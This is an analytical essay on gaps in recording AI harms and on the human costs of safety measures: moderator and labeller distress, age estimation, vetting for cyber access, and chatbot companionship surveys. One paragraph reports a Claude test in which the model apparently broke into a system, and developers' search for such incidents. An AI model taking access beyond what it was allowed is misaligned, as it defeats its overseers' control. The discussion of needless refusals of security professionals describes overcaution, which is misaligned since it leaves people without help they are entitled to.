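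An incident enters a collection only if someone notices the harm, connects it to a model, and reports it somewhere the collectors look. Small differences at each step can produce a huge gap between countries. Imagine 1,000 similar harms in each of two countries:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 50% | 25% |
| They connect it to a model | 40% | 20% |
| They report it where collectors look | 10% | 2% |
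| Incidents recorded | 20 | 1 |

Country B looks 20 times safer, although its people suffered just as much harm. A collection based on X undercounts harm wherever people mostly use other platforms, and searching only in English would make the undercount worse. Claw Times lists agents from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If the study covered only those, it would also miss incidents with the Chinese models that many people use.

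Lawsuits have a similar bias. Mathias Habib's family waited three months without information while Lebanese security forces investigated his devices, and the case became public after his father found American lawyers. A Canadian mother also sued in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Families who can't access the conversations, or don't know they can sue abroad, won't appear among the California lawsuits. The shortage of cases from Hausa or isiZulu speakers therefore doesn't show that chatbots are safe for them, especially since safeguards in such languages are often weaker.

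Even a developer with full records can miss serious incidents. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access, but missed a break-in from January 2026. The company found it only in August, while collecting files for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

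Searches like this could also fill some gaps in public reporting. Once a case reveals a new kind of failure, a developer can look for it in a random sample of conversations in each language and estimate how common it is. That would work for failures visible in the text, such as encouraging a delusion. It wouldn't show what users did afterwards, so finding out how many were harmed would still require asking them or their families.

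## Costs that tests of models do not record

Making a model safer can harm or burden people even if the model then behaves well. Workers read abusive text so that filters can learn to block it, and some adults must show a company their face or passport to get answers it withholds from children. Users may also become lonelier or more dependent over months, which a judge grading single answers won't detect. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from surveys, which can show how many people report a problem but usually not what caused it.

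### People who label harmful material

A filter for violent or sexual text typically learns from examples that people have labelled. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that Kenyan workers labelling text for ChatGPT earned under $2 an hour. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing company hired by OpenAI, and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, *Beyond Content Exposure*, 2026).

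Much of the research on health concerns a closely related job, moderating social media. Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa using a standard ten-question measure of psychological distress. More than half (55%) had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, but the rate varied a lot between groups:

| Group | People | Moderate-to-severe or severe distress |
|---|---|---|
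| Current TikTok moderators | 44 | 32% |
| Former TikTok moderators | 34 | 47% |
| Former Meta moderators | 49 | 78% |

The African moderators' average distress score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 that an earlier survey found among moderators in other regions. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. About 62% of the African sample had left the job, and the researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, where people with grievances may be more likely to respond. But current TikTok moderators alone averaged 17.2, so the former moderators don't account for the whole gap.

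The higher distress among former moderators could mean that the harm lasts, and several described flashbacks or a fear of strangers. It could also mean that the most distressed people quit. Unemployment may also contribute, since former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who hadn't.

All 15 moderators interviewed found their employers' wellness programmes unhelpful. One calculated that the therapists could see only about a fifth of a shift's 200 workers in a day. That still allows each worker roughly one short session a week, so a shortage of therapists may not be the main problem. Moderators also said that counsellors told managers what they heard, which more sessions wouldn't fix.

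*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in about 26% of moderators, both in the United States and in an international sample from India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The American moderators' PTSD symptoms were 1.5 standard deviations more severe than those of data labellers and technical-support staff who didn't expect to see much graphic material. This suggests that the danger comes from the material or the conditions of moderation, not from labelling itself. However, the percentages for the American moderators are consistent with a group of only 19 people, and the workers weren't randomly assigned to their jobs.

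*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that there is little research on the mental health of red-teamers, whose safety work on AI models requires them to write harmful material as well as read it. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), red-teamers complained that their employers didn't acknowledge the psychological toll. One said that managers had replaced men on the team with women, and that a manager had explained that the work could harm the men's health.

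Pay is low even where it is legal. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, who label many kinds of data. In the previous month, men had earned an average of about 26,100 shillings (around $200) from their main employer or platform, and women about 21,800. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover their living and work expenses, by WageIndicator's estimate. The survey took place after Meta ended its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs, so having less of this work would not obviously help the workers.

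Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, told AFP (2025) that it warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task at any time, offers mental-health support and pays at least the local minimum wage. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites a 2025 report in which Scale AI workers in the Philippines said they earned less than the legal minimum. Even if Scale AI does pay the minimum wage, the Kenyan survey shows that such a wage may not be enough to live on. Workers who need the money may also not feel free to stop a task.

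These rates are hard to turn into a total. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that there were 154 to 435 million online gig workers, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, but only some of them label data, and fewer label harmful material.

Raters' poor conditions might also affect the models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that distressed or exhausted raters may judge answers differently. If raters for one contractor share the same schedules and disturbing material, their errors may be biased in the same direction, and averaging more ratings won't remove that bias. This is still a hypothesis, and the paper proposes testing it by auditing raters' working conditions.

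Better protection in other languages will probably require more of this labour. Developers who want good safety data in Hausa or isiZulu can't rely on machine translation, so they will need speakers of those languages to read harmful text. Some of the African moderators wanted software to handle the worst material without human review. This is sensible but will be hardest to do in the languages where filters work badly.

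### Estimating users' ages

OpenAI gives teenagers a version of ChatGPT with extra limits on content such as graphic violence, romantic role-play and unhealthy dieting. To identify these users, it estimates age from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had an account. The estimate can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

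Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can keep using the restricted version or prove their age to an outside company, Persona. Persona may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or both, and the requirements and accepted documents vary by country. It deletes the selfies and documents within seven days and doesn't share them with OpenAI. OpenAI says verification isn't available for every account.

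TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teenage version but didn't say how many. On its help page, OpenAI acknowledges that the system isn't perfect but gives no error rate. If 800 million adults used ChatGPT and the system wrongly classified even 1% of them as teenagers, eight million would have to choose between verifying their age and accepting a teenager's limits.

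The opposite mistake, giving a teenager the adult version, could matter more, but it is harder to notice because the teenager has little reason to complain. In the tests by Mock and colleagues, chatbots failed much less often with a prompt written for teenage users. ChatGPT's teenage version works differently, so its benefit may not be the same, but a teenager mistaken for an adult gets none of it.

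eWeek's *ChatGPT’s New Age Detection System Includes ‘Selfie’ Verification* reports that OpenAI defends age prediction as a way to "treat adults like adults". Without some way to tell users apart, OpenAI would have to restrict everyone or leave children with the adult version. This is a good argument for some kind of check, but error rates determine whether this one is accurate enough and whether its mistakes fall more often on particular groups. For example, the system might easily mistake an adult at evening school who asks for help with homework for a teenager.

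### Vetting security experts and biologists

OpenAI has a vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber (now called Daybreak), to reduce needless refusals of security professionals. The company launched it in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

One benefit was GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled software without its source code. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI first gave access to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

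Both individuals and organisations can apply to the scheme, but approval isn't automatic. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's organisation, its security capabilities and the defensive work it wants to do. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* relays the argument for vetting, which is that risk depends on who is using a model as well as on what it can do. This is persuasive for requests that an engineer and a criminal would word identically, since better judgement wouldn't help the model tell them apart.

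But vetting also changes how a developer should treat everybody else. Suppose 10,000 people want help exploiting a software flaw, and 100 of them are criminals. A vetting scheme admits 80% of the honest people and 10% of the criminals:

| | Honest people | Criminals | Share who are criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before vetting | 9,900 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Admitted | 7,920 | 10 | about 1 in 800 |
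| Not admitted | 1,980 | 90 | about 1 in 23 |

The developer can safely give the admitted group much more help. The people left out are, on average, over four times as risky as the original 10,000. This gives the developer a reason to refuse them more often, even though about 96% of them are honest.

Small organisations and people outside rich countries could easily end up in that group. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them, and a reviewer in California may not recognise a small security firm in Accra. Individuals can apply, so the rules don't formally exclude such people. Approval rates by country and organisation size would show whether the scheme excludes them in practice.

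Privacy protections can also count against an applicant. VPN Central reports that OpenAI may place extra restrictions on some capabilities when it can't see how a customer uses them, for example because the customer has arranged for it to retain no data. A hospital's security team might therefore have to choose between confidentiality and the more helpful model.

Biology raises the same problem, since an honest biologist who can't get vetted for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is left with the stricter Fable 5.1.

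### What users report

In an AISI survey of 2,028 people in the UK, chosen to match the census, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year (reported as "over a third" in AISI's summary). 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. In the United States, 27% of adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University.

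Such figures depend heavily on the wording of the question and on the sample. CIP surveyed about 1,058 people across 70 countries and found that 42.8% used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least weekly, over five times AISI's figure. "Personal issues" could include a question about a tenancy dispute. The sample averages 15 people per country, too few to describe any single country.

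The largest of these surveys, by Gallup and Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab, covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost 40% of young Brazilians used AI daily, compared with 20% in the United States, Canada and the UK. Nearly half of Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12% of Poles did. A failure that affects companion users at the same rate everywhere would therefore reach different numbers of people in each country, and some of them would be much more attached to the chatbot than others.

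Many young people find a chatbot about as easy to talk to as a professional. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports on an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries. In it, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% with friends, 49% with healthcare professionals and 37% with psychologists. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* found that half of American teenagers distrusted AI advice. But younger teenagers trusted companions significantly more than older ones did, so the same bad answer may do more damage to a 13-year-old than to an older teenager.

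Young people in the Gallup study who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to use AI, using AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. A difficult home life, for example, might make someone both lonely and keen to talk to a chatbot.

Following the same people over time gives better evidence. A study in *Psychological Science* tracked more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for 12 months, and The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that talking to chatbots made people lonelier. The researchers recorded major life events, which helps rule out some other explanations. But someone whose marriage is slowly failing might turn to a chatbot months before feeling loneliest, and the chatbot would look like the cause. Randomly assigning people to use chatbots or not would deal with this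 problem.

National trends are even weaker evidence. YouGov found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39% to 29% between September 2025 and May 2026, while people increasingly used chatbots for personal matters. This does not show that chatbots caused the decline.

Service outages are more informative because users don't choose when they happen. AISI studied a Reddit community of Character.AI users and found that one outage raised posting to more than 30 times the hourly average. Many posts during outages described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. Suddenly losing a companion probably distresses some users, but the number of posts doesn't measure how many, since the most attached users are the most likely to post and others may only want to know when the service will return.

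None of these figures counts wrong, harmful or refused answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots hurt more than help people* does not count them either. It asked American adults in June 2026 for their opinion of chatbots as support for loneliness and depression, but did not ask about their own experiences.

A survey could ask people whether a chatbot had recently refused a harmless request, and in which language they had written it. If the true rates were 5% in one language and 10% in another, surveying about 430 users of each language would usually be enough to detect the difference. Gallup's survey included about 1,000 people per country, enough for a similar comparison between countries.

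Users notice refusals and can report them, but they can't report an invented fact they believed or a missing detail they never knew about. To count those failures, researchers would need to ask a representative sample of users to share recent conversations, then have experts who speak the users' languages check the answers.
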